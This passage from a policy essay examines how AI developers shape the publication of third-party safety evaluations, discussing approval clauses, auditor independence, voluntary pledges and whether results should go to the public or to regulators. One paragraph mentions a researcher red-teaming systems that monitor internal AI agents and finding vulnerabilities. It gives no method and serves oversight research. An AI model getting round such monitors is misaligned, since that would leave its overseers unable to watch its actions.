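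Letting a company review an evaluator's report before publication can improve the report if the company may only point out factual mistakes and remove trade secrets. If the contract also requires the company's approval, the company can effectively veto the report. If ten evaluators test a model and the company blocks the four unfavourable reports, the public will see six reports, all favourable.

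METR was unusually frank about these conditions in its August 2025 report on GPT-5. It had worked under a confidentiality agreement and received sensitive information, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. METR said that no other report on its website had required such review and approval. Readers could learn from the disclosure that OpenAI could have stopped publication, though it doesn't show that the company removed anything unfavourable.

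Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually give assessors access to private information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public seldom sees. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a company "softened or withheld" negative findings.

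Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties and standardising contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Under their proposal, companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Several of the researchers work for organisations that test AI models or promote auditing, so they may benefit if companies adopt the proposal. It is still worth considering because they also know what the contracts are like.

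The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers, has proposed minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. Shared conditions should strengthen a small evaluator's position in negotiations, because a company that rejects them can't go to another member for easier terms. But the conditions bind only evaluators and developers that accept them. Signatories to the EU code send the AI Office available reports from outside evaluators, but existing confidentiality obligations still apply.

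Close cooperation between developers and outside researchers can produce unflattering results that become public. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But outsiders can count only the findings that were made public, as with developers' own admissions.

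### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could see many more tests than someone who gets a finished model for a few days, including tests of variants the company never releases. How much the public learns will depend on whether the evaluator can publish a bad result without the company's approval.

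Later that month, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor who reports only to the board may well make a company safer, but customers would not learn about weak results. Both the pledges and the accord are voluntary, so neither gives the public a legal right to see an evaluator's or auditor's findings.

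### Publish everything, or tell a regulator?

The antidepressant trials are the best argument for mandatory publication, because the FDA had the unfavourable results all along but most doctors didn't. Parents and schools choosing chatbots are in much the same position as those doctors.

The comparison may even make confidential reporting on AI look more effective than it is. Unlike the FDA, California's Office of Emergency Services gets only summaries and has no power under SB 53 to stop a release.

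Publishing every result has drawbacks. Some details would help attackers or competitors, and Brundage and colleagues point out that many results need expert interpretation. A publication rule could also discourage testing, because a developer that must publish every bad score has a reason to skip tests it expects to fail, unless the law requires them. Confidential reporting to a regulator weakens that incentive and lets the regulator ask questions that a company would never answer in public.

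As a compromise for models used internally, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish high-level or redacted summaries, share sensitive details with regulators and trusted third parties, and sometimes release more after a delay. The researchers list a lower risk of public reputational damage as one benefit of publishing only summaries. This is a drawback if the aim is to prevent selective publication, because fear of looking bad is the main reason to hide a weak result.

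If developers had to publish every result, outsiders would still need an auditor to confirm that the list was complete and the numbers were real. If developers report only to a regulator, the public can't tell whether they handed over the bad results or whether the regulator acted on them. A law could reduce both problems by requiring a public list of every safety test and an outside check of that list, while keeping dangerous details confidential. None of the four sets of rules requires such a list.
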